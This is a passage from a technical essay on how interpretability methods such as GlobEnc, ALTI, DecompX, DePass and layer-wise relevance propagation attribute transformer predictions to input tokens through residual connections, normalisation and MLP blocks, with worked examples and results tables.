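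Unlike BERT, a small post-norm model, large pre-norm models have a residual stream that grows as blocks add to it. Each block works on a rescaled copy of the stream, so a later block needs a longer output to have the same effect. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) divided the length of each block's output by the length of the stream it joins, using ten maths problems and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle, most of all for attention, and rose again in the last few layers, so no constant share would fit every layer. Some new designs replace the plain sum. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes one in which every block reads a learned weighted mixture of the embedding and earlier outputs, so the residual terms would need those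 weights too.

### GlobEnc and the second half of the layer

After the attention block, BERT's vector goes through the MLP block, a second residual addition and a second LayerNorm. In *GlobEnc*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022) extend the length measurements to the end of the layer, but they leave the MLP block's output out of the tokens' parts because the block is nonlinear and they could not split its output in the same way. Each token's part therefore reaches the second LayerNorm unchanged through the residual connection. The MLP block still affects the frozen standard deviation, but that rescales all the parts at a position equally.

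This omission may be smaller than it sounds. Kobayashi and colleagues later found that, in most layers of BERT and GPT-2, the vector that bypasses the MLP block is more than twice as long as the block's output. The gap is narrower in BERT's tenth and eleventh layers, where the block changes the mixture most.

To cover the whole model, GlobEnc multiplies the layers' matrices of lengths together, as rollout does. Modarressi and colleagues tested which parts of the method matter on BERT fine-tuned for SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. They compared each method's ranking of the tokens with a ranking by gradient saliency. A token's gradient saliency is the length of the vector produced by multiplying its embedding, entry by entry, with the gradient of the correct class's score. The figures are average rank correlations, all after multiplication across layers.

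| Ingredients | Correlation with saliency |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.11 |
| Weights, half-and-half residual | −0.24 |
| Weights, measured residual | 0.19 |
| Vector lengths | 0.44 |
| Lengths, half-and-half residual | 0.48 |
| Lengths, measured residual | 0.73 |
| Lengths, measured residual, first LayerNorm | −0.21 |
| Lengths, measured residual, both LayerNorms (GlobEnc) | 0.77 |

Standard rollout, in the second row, does worse here than attention weights with no residual. Measuring the residual share improves both weights and lengths, while assuming the share is half adds very little to lengths. Multiplying across layers also matters, since GlobEnc's lengths from the last layer alone correlate at only 0.41. Results were similar on two other tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another and detecting hate speech, with 0.78 and 0.72 for the full method.

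The drop to −0.21 is odd, because adding a real component of the model should make the explanation more accurate. Modarressi and colleagues looked at the learned scales of the two LayerNorms and found that each has a few extreme entries. Where one LayerNorm strongly enlarges a dimension, the other tends to shrink it. They suspect that the two effects partly cancel in the full layer, and that stopping after the first LayerNorm leaves the distortion in place.

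An invented example shows how this could reverse a ranking. Ignoring the mean and the divisor, two tokens contribute the parts (3, 0) and (0, 1), with lengths 3 and 1. A first scale of (0.2, 2) turns them into (0.6, 0) and (0, 2), so the weaker token now ranks higher. A second scale of (5, 0.5) restores (3, 0) and (0, 1). The context-mixing ratio can't detect such a reversal because it combines all the other tokens, and it fell only from 22.3% to 18.8% with the first LayerNorm.

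### What agreement with gradients is worth

These correlations are meaningful only if gradient saliency is a good standard, and there are reasons to doubt that. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, so it may not reflect the effect of removing a word, which is a large change. Variants of gradient saliency also often disagree with one another. The variant used here is a length, so it has no sign. A method can therefore match it perfectly without distinguishing evidence for the prediction from evidence against it.

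*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* uses a different standard, the fall in the probability of the correct word after blanking out each token in turn. The task was number agreement, such as choosing between "has" and "have" for a masked verb. On fine-tuned BERT, the rank correlation with these falls was 0.14 for vector lengths, −0.05 after adding the measured residual, −0.17 after also adding the first LayerNorm, and −0.09 for GlobEnc. The paper's own method had the best score, 0.31. It zeroes one token's value vector in a layer, keeps the attention weights fixed, and measures how far the layer's output moves.

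The measured residual seemed very valuable in the GlobEnc experiment but made results worse in this one. Both the task and the standard changed between experiments, so we can't tell which change caused this. I would not take the 0.77 as evidence that GlobEnc identifies the words BERT needed.

### ALTI's distance to the output

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, split the attention block in the same way but object to measuring each part by its length, for two reasons. A long vector contributes little to a sum that points in a different direction. Also, a few dimensions in these models have unusually large values, and these dominate Euclidean length because it squares every entry.

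Their method, ALTI, asks how close each part comes to the block's whole output. It uses L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between entries without squaring them. If Tⱼ is token j's part and y is the output, the score before rescaling is

max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − Tⱼ‖₁)

A part that equals the whole output y scores the full L1 length of y. A part whose L1 distance from y is at least that length scores zero. ALTI divides the scores by their total so that they add up to 1, then multiplies the layers' score matrices together as in rollout.

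In the two-token example, direction makes no difference. The output is (1.5, 1.25), with an L1 length of 2.75, and the distances are 1.25 for token 1 and 1.5 for token 2. Subtracting each distance from 2.75 gives scores of 1.5 and 1.25, the same as the lengths of the two parts. Direction does matter for the parts (3, 1) and (−1, 0), which add up to (2, 1). The second part gets 24% of the credit by Euclidean length, but ALTI gives it zero because it points away from the result.

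Ferrando and colleagues tested this by removing up to half of a text's tokens, starting with the highest-scoring, and averaging the fall in the predicted class's probability. For BERT on SST-2, the average fall was 0.074 with rollout, 0.174 with GlobEnc and 0.317 with ALTI. Most of ALTI's gain comes from comparing vectors with the output. Replacing L1 distance with Euclidean distance in that comparison lowered the result only to 0.300, while using vector lengths instead of the comparison lowered it to 0.134.

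ALTI does well with only the first of the two LayerNorms in GlobEnc, and adding the second made a negligible difference. The damage in the GlobEnc experiment therefore seems to come from combining one LayerNorm with plain length. On the number-agreement test, ALTI scored 0.19, better than GlobEnc but still a weak correlation. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) found that ALTI also matches the words people mark as important better than rollout does, with 59.0 against 27.9 on a scale where chance is 50. That score measures plausibility, however, and is little evidence of faithfulness.

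### Whether a token helped or hurt

ALTI gives zero to any part that opposes the output, whereas Cunningham and Cirone give it a negative score. They take the dot product of each token's vector with the attention output and divide by the output's squared length, so the scores add up to 1. For the parts (3, 1) and (−1, 0), the scores are 1.4 and −0.4. They then removed value vectors from four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured how much worse the models predicted text. Ranking the vectors by the size of their projection onto the output worked best, followed by ranking by length and then by attention weight. They left the heavily attended but nearly empty tokens out of the main test, since removing those harms predictions disproportionately.

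This kind of opposition is common. In the Llama model that Csordás and colleagues studied, blocks in much of the first half of the network tend to add vectors that point against the existing residual stream, erasing part of it. If contributions are measured by vector length, this erasure counts like any other contribution.

Even a signed projection only measures how a token's part aligns with the block's output, and a token can have a positive projection and still make the prediction worse. Projecting the two tokens' parts onto (1.5, 1.25) gives 0.59 for token 1 and 0.41 for token 2. Token 1 has the larger projection even though its net effect is to lower the logit.

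Like attention weights, these scores don't depend on the class. Taking the dot product of each part with the readout vector, instead of measuring its length, fixes this. The scores are then 1.5 and 1.25 for the original class, and −1.5 and 1.25 for the second class, whose readout vector is (−1, 1).

These dot products are signed and specific to a class, but for the original class they add up to 2.75, which is 2 less than the logit of 4.75. The difference comes from the neuron, which responds to both tokens at once.

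## How can a decomposition pass through the MLP block's nonlinearity?

To account for the missing 2, we have to divide the neuron's output between the two tokens. The pre-activation is easy to divide because it is a dot product. Token 1's part of the stream is (1.5, 0), which gives −1.5 with the input weights (−1, 2), and token 2's part is (0, 1.25), which gives 2.5. These add up to the pre-activation of 1.0. But the ReLU of −1.5 is 0 and the ReLU of 2.5 is 2.5, so putting the parts through the ReLU separately gives a total of 2.5 instead of 1.0. In general, if g is an activation function and s₁ to sₙ are the tokens' parts of a pre-activation,

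g(s₁ + … + sₙ) ≠ g(s₁) + … + g(sₙ)

*Why bother with geometry?* (2023) lists three ways researchers had dealt with the nonlinearity. Some left out the MLP block, as GlobEnc and ALTI do. Some used only activation functions with convenient mathematical properties. Others replaced the activation function with a straight line, which works because multiplying a sum by a constant is the same as multiplying each part by it.

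One could also approximate a whole MLP block with a single linear map for all inputs. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026) fits such a map by least squares and measures how much of the variance in the block's output it explains. If an attribution used this map, the part of the output that the map misses would not be assigned to any token. Token decompositions avoid this by choosing a separate line for each neuron and each input, so that the line always passes through the neuron's actual activation.

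### One slope per neuron

The simplest line also passes through the origin. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, the successor to GlobEnc, divide a neuron's activation by its pre-activation and multiply each token's part by the result:

token j's share = sⱼ × g(s)/s, where s = s₁ + … + sₙ

The shares add up to g(s). For ReLU, the slope g(s)/s is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. GELU multiplies s by the probability that a standard normal variable is below s, so its slope is that probability, which lies between 0 and 1.

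In their 2023 study of MLP blocks, Kobayashi and colleagues took a different route, through integrated gradients. This method moves all the inputs of a function in a straight line from a baseline to their actual values and averages the gradient along the way. Each input's contribution is its own change multiplied by its average gradient, and the contributions add up to the change in the function's output. Kobayashi and colleagues use the method only at the activation function, with the tokens' parts as inputs and a baseline of zero. Every part has the same gradient, because the function depends only on their sum, and token j's share is

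sⱼ × ∫₀¹ g′(as) da

As a goes from 0 to 1, g(as) goes from g(0) to g(s), and its rate of change is s × g′(as). The integral of g′(as) over this range is therefore (g(s) − g(0))/s. If g(0) = 0, this is g(s)/s, the slope that DecompX uses. Kobayashi and colleagues call DecompX's treatment a coarse approximation and their own exact, but the two rules give the same shares when applied to the same parts.

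The condition g(0) = 0 holds for ReLU, GELU and tanh. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, had already pointed out that g(s)/s is the average gradient for ReLU and tanh. They also found that the slope rule fails for the sigmoid function because it equals 0.5 at zero, so g(s)/s becomes extremely large when s is small and a few inputs get nearly all the credit.

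The equivalence applies to one neuron at a time. Running integrated gradients on the whole network, from the embeddings to the logit, generally gives different scores. As Ancona and colleagues note, the chain rule doesn't hold for average gradients, so multiplying the average slopes of successive layers doesn't give the average slope of the whole network.

The line can also be the activation function's tangent at the actual pre-activation, which has a slope and an intercept. *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (2023) uses this version. With ReLU, the tangent and the line through the origin are the same. If the example's neuron used GELU, its activation at 1.0 would be 0.84. The line through the origin would have a slope of 0.84 and give the tokens contributions of −1.26 and 2.10. The tangent would have a slope of 1.08 and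 give them −1.62 and 2.71, plus an intercept of −0.24 that is not assigned to either token.

### The slope rule on the two-token example

The example's neuron is on, so its slope is 1.

| Step at position 2 | Token 1 | Token 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream after attention | (1.5, 0) | (0, 1.25) | (1.5, 1.25) |
| Pre-activation | −1.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| MLP output | (0, −3) | (0, 5) | (0, 2) |
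| Final vector | (1.5, −3) | (0, 6.25) | (1.5, 3.25) |
| Logit, readout (1, 1) | −1.5 | 6.25 | 4.75 |
| Logit, readout (−1, 1) | −4.5 | 6.25 | 1.75 |

The neuron contributes −3 to token 1's score and +5 to token 2's, so their total scores are −1.5 and 6.25. Token 1 counts against the prediction even though it has three quarters of the attention. It counts against the prediction even more for the second class, because its direct contribution is also negative there.

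We can compare these scores with the effects of zeroing each token while keeping the attention weights fixed. Token 1's score of −1.5 matches its effect exactly, because the neuron stays on as token 1 is removed, so the ReLU is linear throughout. Token 2's score is 6.25, but zeroing it lowers the logit by only 3.25. The frozen line would take the neuron's contribution down to −3, whereas the real ReLU stops at zero.

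The rule fails more badly when a neuron is off. Suppose we change the neuron's first input weight from −1 to −2. Token 1's part of the pre-activation becomes −3, the total becomes −0.5, and the neuron adds nothing to the logit. The rule then has no neuron output to divide, so the tokens' scores are just their direct contributions, 1.5 and 1.25. But zeroing token 1 would turn the neuron on and raise the logit from 2.75 to 6.25, so token 1 gets a positive score even though it lowers the logit by 3.5. Any rule that divides up the neuron's actual output has this problem, whatever proportions it uses.

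### Biases and gated neurons

Most real neurons also add a bias to the pre-activation. Kobayashi and colleagues treat the bias as a contributor separate from the tokens. With a bias of 1, the example's pre-activation would be 2.0, made up of −1.5 from token 1, 2.5 from token 2 and 1 from the bias.

DecompX instead distributes each bias vector b over the tokens, so that their scores alone add up to the logit. If zₖ is token k's part of the vector that b joins, token k receives this fraction of b:

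ωₖ = |b · zₖ| / Σⱼ |b · zⱼ|

In the example, the fractions are 1.5/4 and 2.5/4, so the tokens' parts become −1.125 and 3.125, compared with −1.5 and 2.5 when the bias stays separate. Modarressi and colleagues reason that a bias affects a token's vector most when the vector is long and lies along the same line as the bias, but they don't claim that this is the only sensible choice. Both methods use the same slope, but their token scores can differ because they treat the biases differently.

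Gated neurons, such as the SwiGLU neurons in most current models, also require a rule for dividing terms that depend on two tokens. A gated neuron's output is a product of two quantities, each a sum over tokens. If the sums are u and v, the product contains terms such as u₁v₂, which depends on tokens 1 and 2. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) argue in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* that such a term should go only to the inputs involved in it, but this doesn't settle how much each should get. For a plain product uv, integrated gradients with a zero baseline divides each cross term equally between its two tokens, so token j gets (uⱼv + uvⱼ)/2.

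Slopes that work for ordinary neurons can also fail for gated neurons, which multiply two activations together. Ancona and colleagues show that when a network contains such multiplications, the scores from DeepLIFT, an older method that uses slopes measured from a baseline, no longer add up to the output. Kobayashi and colleagues say their decomposition covers SwiGLU, but they measured no models with gated neurons.

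### Sharing by softmax

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, do not draw a line at all. They keep the neuron's activation at its actual value and divide it with a softmax over the tokens' parts:

token j's share = g(s) × exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

In the two-token example, the parts −1.5 and 2.5 give token 1 about 2% of the neuron's output and token 2 about 98%. The final scores are 1.54 for token 1 and 3.21 for token 2, so token 1's score is positive, whereas the slope rule makes it negative.

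The sign changed because softmax fractions are always positive, so every token gets credit with the same sign as the neuron's output, even if it lowered the pre-activation. A token whose part is zero also gets a share, since exp(0) = 1. If one token contributes 2.5 to a pre-activation and a hundred others contribute nothing, softmax gives the first token only 11% of the output, whereas the slope rule would give it all of the output.

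Softmax shares also depend on how the tokens are grouped. In one example from Hong and colleagues, the tokenizer splits the surname Darrieux into three fragments, which score 2.00, 2.69 and 1.36, for a total of 6.05. When the name is treated as a single component from the start, it scores 4.12. The slope rule is linear in the parts, so for a given pre-activation, grouping wouldn't change the total.

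All of these rules recover the model's logit exactly, provided the method also distributes or tracks the biases. Exact recovery is a useful check on the calculation, but we can't use it to determine which rule is right. Deng and colleagues note that there are infinitely many ways to divide a single number among several inputs.

### Carrying vectors through the layers

The method also has to combine results across layers. GlobEnc and ALTI reduce each token's vector to a single number in each layer, then multiply these numbers across layers as rollout does. DecompX and DePass instead carry the vectors themselves from one layer to the next.

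The difference matters because later blocks respond to direction. Suppose a position holds (3, 0) from token A and (0, 1) from token B. By length, A accounts for 75% of it. If a head in the next layer takes only the second entry from this position, everything it passes on comes from B. Rollout would still give A 75% of the credit, because it keeps A's share but not which entry A's contribution was in. If we put the two vectors through the head separately, A's contribution becomes zero.

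At the start, each position's vector consists entirely of its own token's embedding. From then on, both methods keep a separate vector xⱼ←ₖ for the part of position j that came from input token k. The attention block updates these with the weights frozen at their actual values:

zᵢ←ₖ = Σₕ Σⱼ αʰᵢⱼ xⱼ←ₖ Wʰ

Here h runs over the heads, and Wʰ is head h's value-output map. The residual connection adds xᵢ←ₖ to this, and the normalisation divides every part by a frozen value. The MLP block then applies the slope or softmax rule to each neuron. A text with n tokens needs n vectors at each of its n positions, so memory use grows with the square of the text's length. Relevance propagation can compute the same decomposition backward from a single logit without storing all these vectors.

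After the last layer, each token's vector goes through the output head. In a language model, the head takes the vector's dot product with the readout vector of the chosen next token, as in the example. BERT's classifier head includes another small network with a tanh activation, and DecompX applies the slope rule there as well. The result is a signed score for every token and every class, and the scores for each class add up to its logit.

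To show what this adds, Hong and colleagues used the prompt "The capital of France is" and computed scores for two possible next words, "Paris" and "known".

| Token | DePass, "Paris" | DePass, "known" | Rollout, either word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | −0.30 | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| The | 1.20 | 1.91 | 0.13 |
| capital | 8.94 | 6.00 | 0.13 |
| of | 1.02 | 1.41 | 0.13 |
| France | 5.06 | 1.80 | 0.13 |
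| is | 1.20 | 1.41 | 0.13 |

Rollout gives all five words the same score, whichever word comes next. DePass gives "France" 5.06 for "Paris" but 1.80 for "known", which makes sense because many sentences could continue with "known". The scores of about 1 for "The", "of" and "is" may come partly from the softmax, which gives every token a share.

### What MLP blocks do to the mixture

Once we can divide an MLP block's output among the tokens, we can check whether the block changes their relative contributions. Kobayashi and colleagues did this for 13 models, including GPT-2, Meta's OPT, and several sizes of BERT and RoBERTa. They mapped the length of the vector each token contributes to each position, before and after each component. They measured the change as 1 minus the rank correlation between the two maps, so 0 means the order stayed the same.

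Averaged over layers, the MLP changed the map by 0.21 in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2. Normalisation changed it more, by 0.27 and 0.38 respectively. The MLP's effect was largest in the third and ninth to eleventh layers of BERT and in the early layers of GPT-2. Other models gave broadly similar results, so attributions that skip the MLP block or normalisation miss real changes in the mixture.

Kobayashi and colleagues then found that many of the token pairs the MLP strengthens most combine into a longer word or a set phrase. In BERT's first layer, the top pairs included "det" with "our", "soap" with "opera" and "art" with "deco". In GPT-2's third layer, they included "rather" with "than". BERT's eleventh layer mostly strengthened the links between repeated occurrences of a word, such as "highway" and "highway". One of the researchers sorted the top 50 pairs in each layer into categories by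 hand, so the exact proportions involve some judgement. Word co-occurrence doesn't fully explain the pattern, since its correlation with the MLP's effect was only 0.06 to 0.14.

Much of the MLP's effect on the map disappears soon afterwards. The residual connection adds back a vector that is usually longer than the MLP's output, and the next normalisation reduces the change further. Kobayashi and colleagues traced this further reduction to a few dimensions where the MLP's output is unusually large and the normalisation's learned scale is small. When they ignored the 1% of dimensions with the smallest scale, the MLP's average effect on the map shrank to 0.09 in BERT and 0.02 in GPT-2.

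This makes the first set of figures less impressive. A map based on Euclidean length gives a lot of weight to a few large entries, which is also one reason ALTI uses L1 distance. If the next normalisation shrinks those entries, the map may have changed much more than the next block's input. To measure how much the MLP block matters for attribution, we need a test on the model's predictions.

The choice of integrated gradients matters less here. Kobayashi and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the measurements on ten short inputs to BERT-tiny with Shapley values, which average a token's effect over all combinations of tokens that could already be present. The Shapley calculation took more than 15 minutes for a 15-token input, while integrated gradients took less than a second.

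### How well DecompX did

Modarressi and colleagues tested DecompX on BERT-base fine-tuned for four tasks: SST-2, MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another), QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) and HateXplain (hate speech detection). They replaced the highest-scoring tokens with BERT's mask token, which the model saw in training, and recorded the fall in the predicted class's probability. The table gives the average fall over all the proportions they masked, and a larger fall is better.

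| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| GlobEnc with the MLP | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Integrated gradients, whole model | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |
| DecompX without biases | 0.635 | 0.705 | 0.437 | 0.615 |
| DecompX without the MLP | 0.494 | 0.601 | 0.452 | 0.546 |
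| DecompX without the classification head | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |

DecompX beats the earlier methods on every task, and by a lot on SST-2 and HateXplain. It also does well at finding the tokens that are enough for a prediction. When Modarressi and colleagues kept only the top 10% of tokens on SST-2, as ranked by DecompX, the model's accuracy fell by 2.64 percentage points from 92.89%, compared with 7.34 points for the next best vector-based method and 15.6 for the best gradient-based one.

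The MLP block accounts for only some of this. Leaving it out worsens DecompX's score by 0.133 on SST-2 and 0.102 on MNLI, but by almost nothing on QNLI. In a related test that measures the model's accuracy after masking, DecompX did slightly better on QNLI without the MLP. Adding the MLP to GlobEnc improved its score on all four tasks, by 0.005 to 0.035.

The classification head matters more than the MLP on all four tasks. Without the head, a token's contribution can only be measured by the length of its final vector, which has no sign and doesn't depend on the class. In the two-token example, the final vectors (1.5, −3) and (0, 6.25) have lengths of about 3.4 and 6.25, so token 1 would again appear to support the prediction. Such tokens are common in sentiment classification, because a mostly positive review can contain negative words.

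This also affects the comparison with older methods. GlobEnc scores tokens by vector length, and Modarressi and colleagues did the same for integrated gradients in this test, taking the length of each token's gradient vector. A version of integrated gradients that kept the signs would have been a fairer comparison. When both methods use lengths, DecompX without its head beats GlobEnc with the MLP on three tasks but loses on SST-2, by 0.288 to 0.326. Carrying whole vectors through the layers seems to help, but much less than the headline results suggest.

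In these tests, leaving the biases out gives slightly better results than distributing them on three of the four tasks. Modarressi and colleagues keep them for interpretation, because without them the scores don't add up to the logit, and special tokens such as the separator get more weight than seems warranted.

These results fit poorly with the number-agreement test in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, where the best method zeroes a single token's value vector. Modarressi and colleagues found that this method did badly on SST-2 and MNLI with RoBERTa. They say differences in set-up may have contributed, but they mainly blame the original test, which blanked out one token at a time. In "The movie was great and amusing", removing either adjective alone may change nothing, so both would look unimportant. The objection is sound, but it applies less to the number-agreement task, which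 usually depends on one noun.

DecompX matched human judgement about as well as ALTI on the plausibility test by Ferreira and colleagues, scoring 58.5 with the classification head and 57.5 without it, compared with ALTI's 59.0. Modarressi and colleagues tested DecompX only on English text classification and lacked the resources to test it on larger models such as GPT-2 and T5.

### How well DePass did

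Hong and colleagues tested DePass on Llama and Qwen language models with up to 70 billion parameters. To test explanations of individual predictions, they used factual prompts such as "Audible.com is owned by" and sentences where the model must identify who receives an object. On a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, masking the tokens DePass ranked highest changed the probability of the correct answer much more than masking those ranked highest by integrated gradients, rollout and other gradient or attention methods. When they kept the top-ranked tokens and masked the rest, all the methods performed about equally, with the attention-based ones slightly ahead. The comparison did not include DecompX or relevance propagation.

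Hong and colleagues compared the softmax with two other ways of dividing each neuron's output, using factual prompts and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. One of these, which divides the activation linearly among the parts, appears to be the slope rule or something close to it. When they masked the top 10% of tokens, the probability of the correct answer changed by 81% with the softmax and 59% with the linear rule. When they instead kept only the top half of the tokens, the probability was off by 82% with the softmax and 92% with the linear rule.

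This is surprising because the softmax can't show when a token lowers a neuron's activation. One possible reason is that the slope rule can produce large scores that cancel out. If two tokens contribute −10 and 11 to a pre-activation, the neuron's activation is only 1, but the slope rule passes on −10 and 11. Such scores might build up over dozens of layers, while softmax shares never exceed the neuron's output. The evidence comes from one model and one dataset, and Llama's neurons are gated, so it doesn't show that the softmax would also be better in BERT. Hong and colleagues describe the softmax as heuristic in origin.

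The same decomposition can explain a quantity inside the model instead of a logit, because one can take the dot product of each token's vector with any direction. Hong and colleagues used this to find misleading words in a prompt. They trained linear classifiers to recognise from a model's internal vectors whether a statement was true. Then they gave models a question along with a false statement and used the classifiers in two ways to choose which tokens to mask. An existing method, TACS, masks the tokens whose own vectors the classifiers label untruthful. The DePass version traces those vectors back to the input tokens that contributed most to them, and masks the same number of these tokens instead.

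They tested both on CounterFact, where the model completes a factual sentence, and on TruthfulQA, where it chooses between a correct and an incorrect answer. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | CounterFact: misled | TACS | DePass | TruthfulQA: misled | TACS | DePass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10.2 | 25.7 | 43.1 | 33.1 | 43.6 | 46.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4.9 | 13.1 | 34.9 | 38.9 | 49.3 | 53.0 |
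| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3 | 16.0 | 59.2 | 70.3 | 71.5 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.5 | 33.3 | 55.6 | 65.6 | 74.5 | 76.9 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 3.5 | 17.8 | 43.3 | 46.1 | 60.1 | 51.9 |
| Qwen2 7B | 6.5 | 23.9 | 29.7 | 47.3 | 68.4 | 64.9 |

DePass did better in ten of the twelve cases. On CounterFact, it brought Llama 3.1 8B almost back to the 60.6% the model scored without any false statement. A vector that looks untruthful may belong to a harmless word that follows the false one and has absorbed information from it. Tracing the vector back to its sources should therefore find the false word more often, which would explain the large gains.

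On TruthfulQA, DePass's gains over TACS were smaller, and TACS did better with both Qwen2 models. With the smaller Qwen2 model, DePass scored 51.9%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, while TACS scored 60.1%. Hong and colleagues don't explain why TACS did better with these models. They also didn't repeat this experiment with a different rule for the MLP blocks, so we can't tell how much of the result depends on the softmax.

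## How does relevance propagation carry a prediction back through residual connections and MLP blocks?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the logit and works backward, whereas the decompositions described so far start with the input tokens and work forward. LRP divides the logit among the numbers that fed into it, then divides each share among the numbers one step earlier, and continues until it reaches the embeddings. A token's score is the sum of the shares that reach its embedding.

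Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) for image classifiers in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, two years before the first transformer. LRP divides a network's output into shares called relevance scores. The scores in every layer must add up to the output, a constraint called conservation. The paper defines LRP by such constraints instead of by a single algorithm, since many ways of dividing an output satisfy conservation and some of them make poor explanations. One of its examples divides a sum in proportion to the absolute values of its terms, which gives every term a score with the same sign as the total, even terms that pulled the total down. Conservation alone is therefore not enough to choose a rule, and each kind of step in the network needs a rule that makes sense for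 it.

### Rules for linear layers, activations and residual additions

Most steps in a transformer are linear. Each output zⱼ of a linear layer is a sum of terms xᵢwᵢⱼ, one for each input, plus a bias bⱼ. LRP divides the output's relevance Rⱼ in proportion to these terms:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

The sum over j adds up the relevance input i receives from all the outputs it feeds into. If a term has the opposite sign to the total, its share has the opposite sign to the relevance being divided.

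The bias takes a share of bⱼ/zⱼ, which goes no further back. With the bias of 1 considered earlier, half of the example neuron's relevance would go to the bias, so the tokens' scores alone would no longer add up to the logit. Achtibat and colleagues treat a bias as one more input with a fixed value of 1, so they count its relevance as preserved. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) suggests checking one's code by setting every bias to zero, in which case the token scores should add up to the logit.

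When positive and negative terms nearly cancel, zⱼ is close to zero and the shares can become enormous. Bach and colleagues therefore add a small constant ε to the size of the divisor:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ xᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε × sign(zⱼ)) × Rⱼ

This is the epsilon rule. The constant also absorbs some relevance, and a very large ε would absorb nearly all of it.

An activation function has one input and one output, so the identity rule passes the neuron's relevance unchanged from its activation to its pre-activation. The function's shape matters only because it determines the size of the neuron's output, and therefore how much relevance the neuron receives from the layer above.

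A residual addition is a linear layer in which both weights are 1. If an entry of the residual stream is a + b, with a from the residual path and b from the block, the residual path gets a/(a + b) of that entry's relevance and the block gets b/(a + b).

We can apply the same rules to attention by treating the attention weights as constants, which makes the attention block linear in the value vectors. Normalisation also becomes linear if we treat its divisor as a constant. Other rules also assign some relevance to the attention weights.

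### The two-token example in reverse

The example's final vector is (1.5, 3.25) and the readout vector is (1, 1), so its two entries start with relevances of 1.5 and 3.25. The first entry came entirely through the residual path around the MLP block. The second is the sum of 1.25 from that path and 2 from the neuron. The logit of 4.75 therefore splits into 2.75 for the residual path and 2 for the neuron.

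| Relevance of | First entry | Second entry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final vector | 1.5 | 3.25 | 4.75 |
| Residual path around the MLP block | 1.5 | 1.25 | 2.75 |
| MLP output | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Neuron's inputs | −3 | 5 | 2 |
| Stream after attention | −1.5 | 6.25 | 4.75 |
| Token 1, through attention | −1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Token 2, through attention | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Token 2, through the residual path | 0 | 5 | 5 |

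The neuron's pre-activation of 1.0 is the sum of −1.5 from the first entry and 2.5 from the second. Dividing the neuron's relevance of 2 in these proportions gives −3 and 5. The stream after attention feeds both the neuron and the residual path, so its relevance is the sum of the relevance passed back along both. The stream's second entry, 1.25, is the sum of 1 from token 2's embedding and 0.25 from attention, which receive relevance of 5 and 1.25. Token 1 ends up with −1.5 and token 2 with 6.25, the same values that the slope rule gives in the forward direction.

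### Why both directions give the same answer

The identity rule and the slope rule are equivalent. If token j contributes sⱼ to a neuron's pre-activation s, the backward pass assigns the token a fraction sⱼ/s of the neuron's relevance. The neuron's relevance is proportional to g(s), so the token's relevance is proportional to sⱼ × g(s)/s, which is its share under the slope rule.

This also holds for the whole network. Once we freeze the attention weights, the neurons' slopes and the normalisation divisors, every remaining step is linear, so the steps combine into a single linear map from the embeddings to the logit. The forward method passes each token's vector through these steps, then takes the dot product with the readout vector. LRP starts with the readout vector and works backward to compute the weight the map gives to each entry of each embedding. Both orders give the same product because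 matrix multiplication is associative.

In the example, the dot product of the readout vector with the neuron's output weights is 2, and the slope is 1. Multiplying the input weights (−1, 2) by both numbers gives (−2, 4). The residual path adds the readout vector, (1, 1), so the logit's weights on the stream after attention are (−1, 5). That stream contains 0.75 times token 1's vector (2, 0) and 1.25 times token 2's vector (0, 1). The dot products of these scaled vectors with (−1, 5) are again −1.5 and 6.25.

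The choice between a forward decomposition and a backward pass is mainly practical. A forward decomposition produces the scores for every class in one run. A backward pass explains one logit at a time, but it needs less memory and gives a relevance score for every neuron and block it passes through.

Because of this equivalence, the tests of DecompX are also evidence about LRP with frozen attention weights, apart from how DecompX distributes biases. The equivalence doesn't extend to DePass, because its softmax shares are not a linear function of the tokens' parts.

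### Gradient × Input and what it loses

The weights that the frozen map gives to the embeddings are its gradient, and deep learning software computes gradients automatically. An older attribution method, Gradient × Input, multiplies each entry of an embedding by the gradient of the output with respect to that entry and adds up the products. On a purely linear network it gives the same scores as LRP. In a linear layer, the gradient at input i is Σⱼ wᵢⱼ dⱼ, where dⱼ is the gradient at output j. The relevance of output j is Rⱼ = zⱼdⱼ, so we can replace dⱼ by Rⱼ/zⱼ and get

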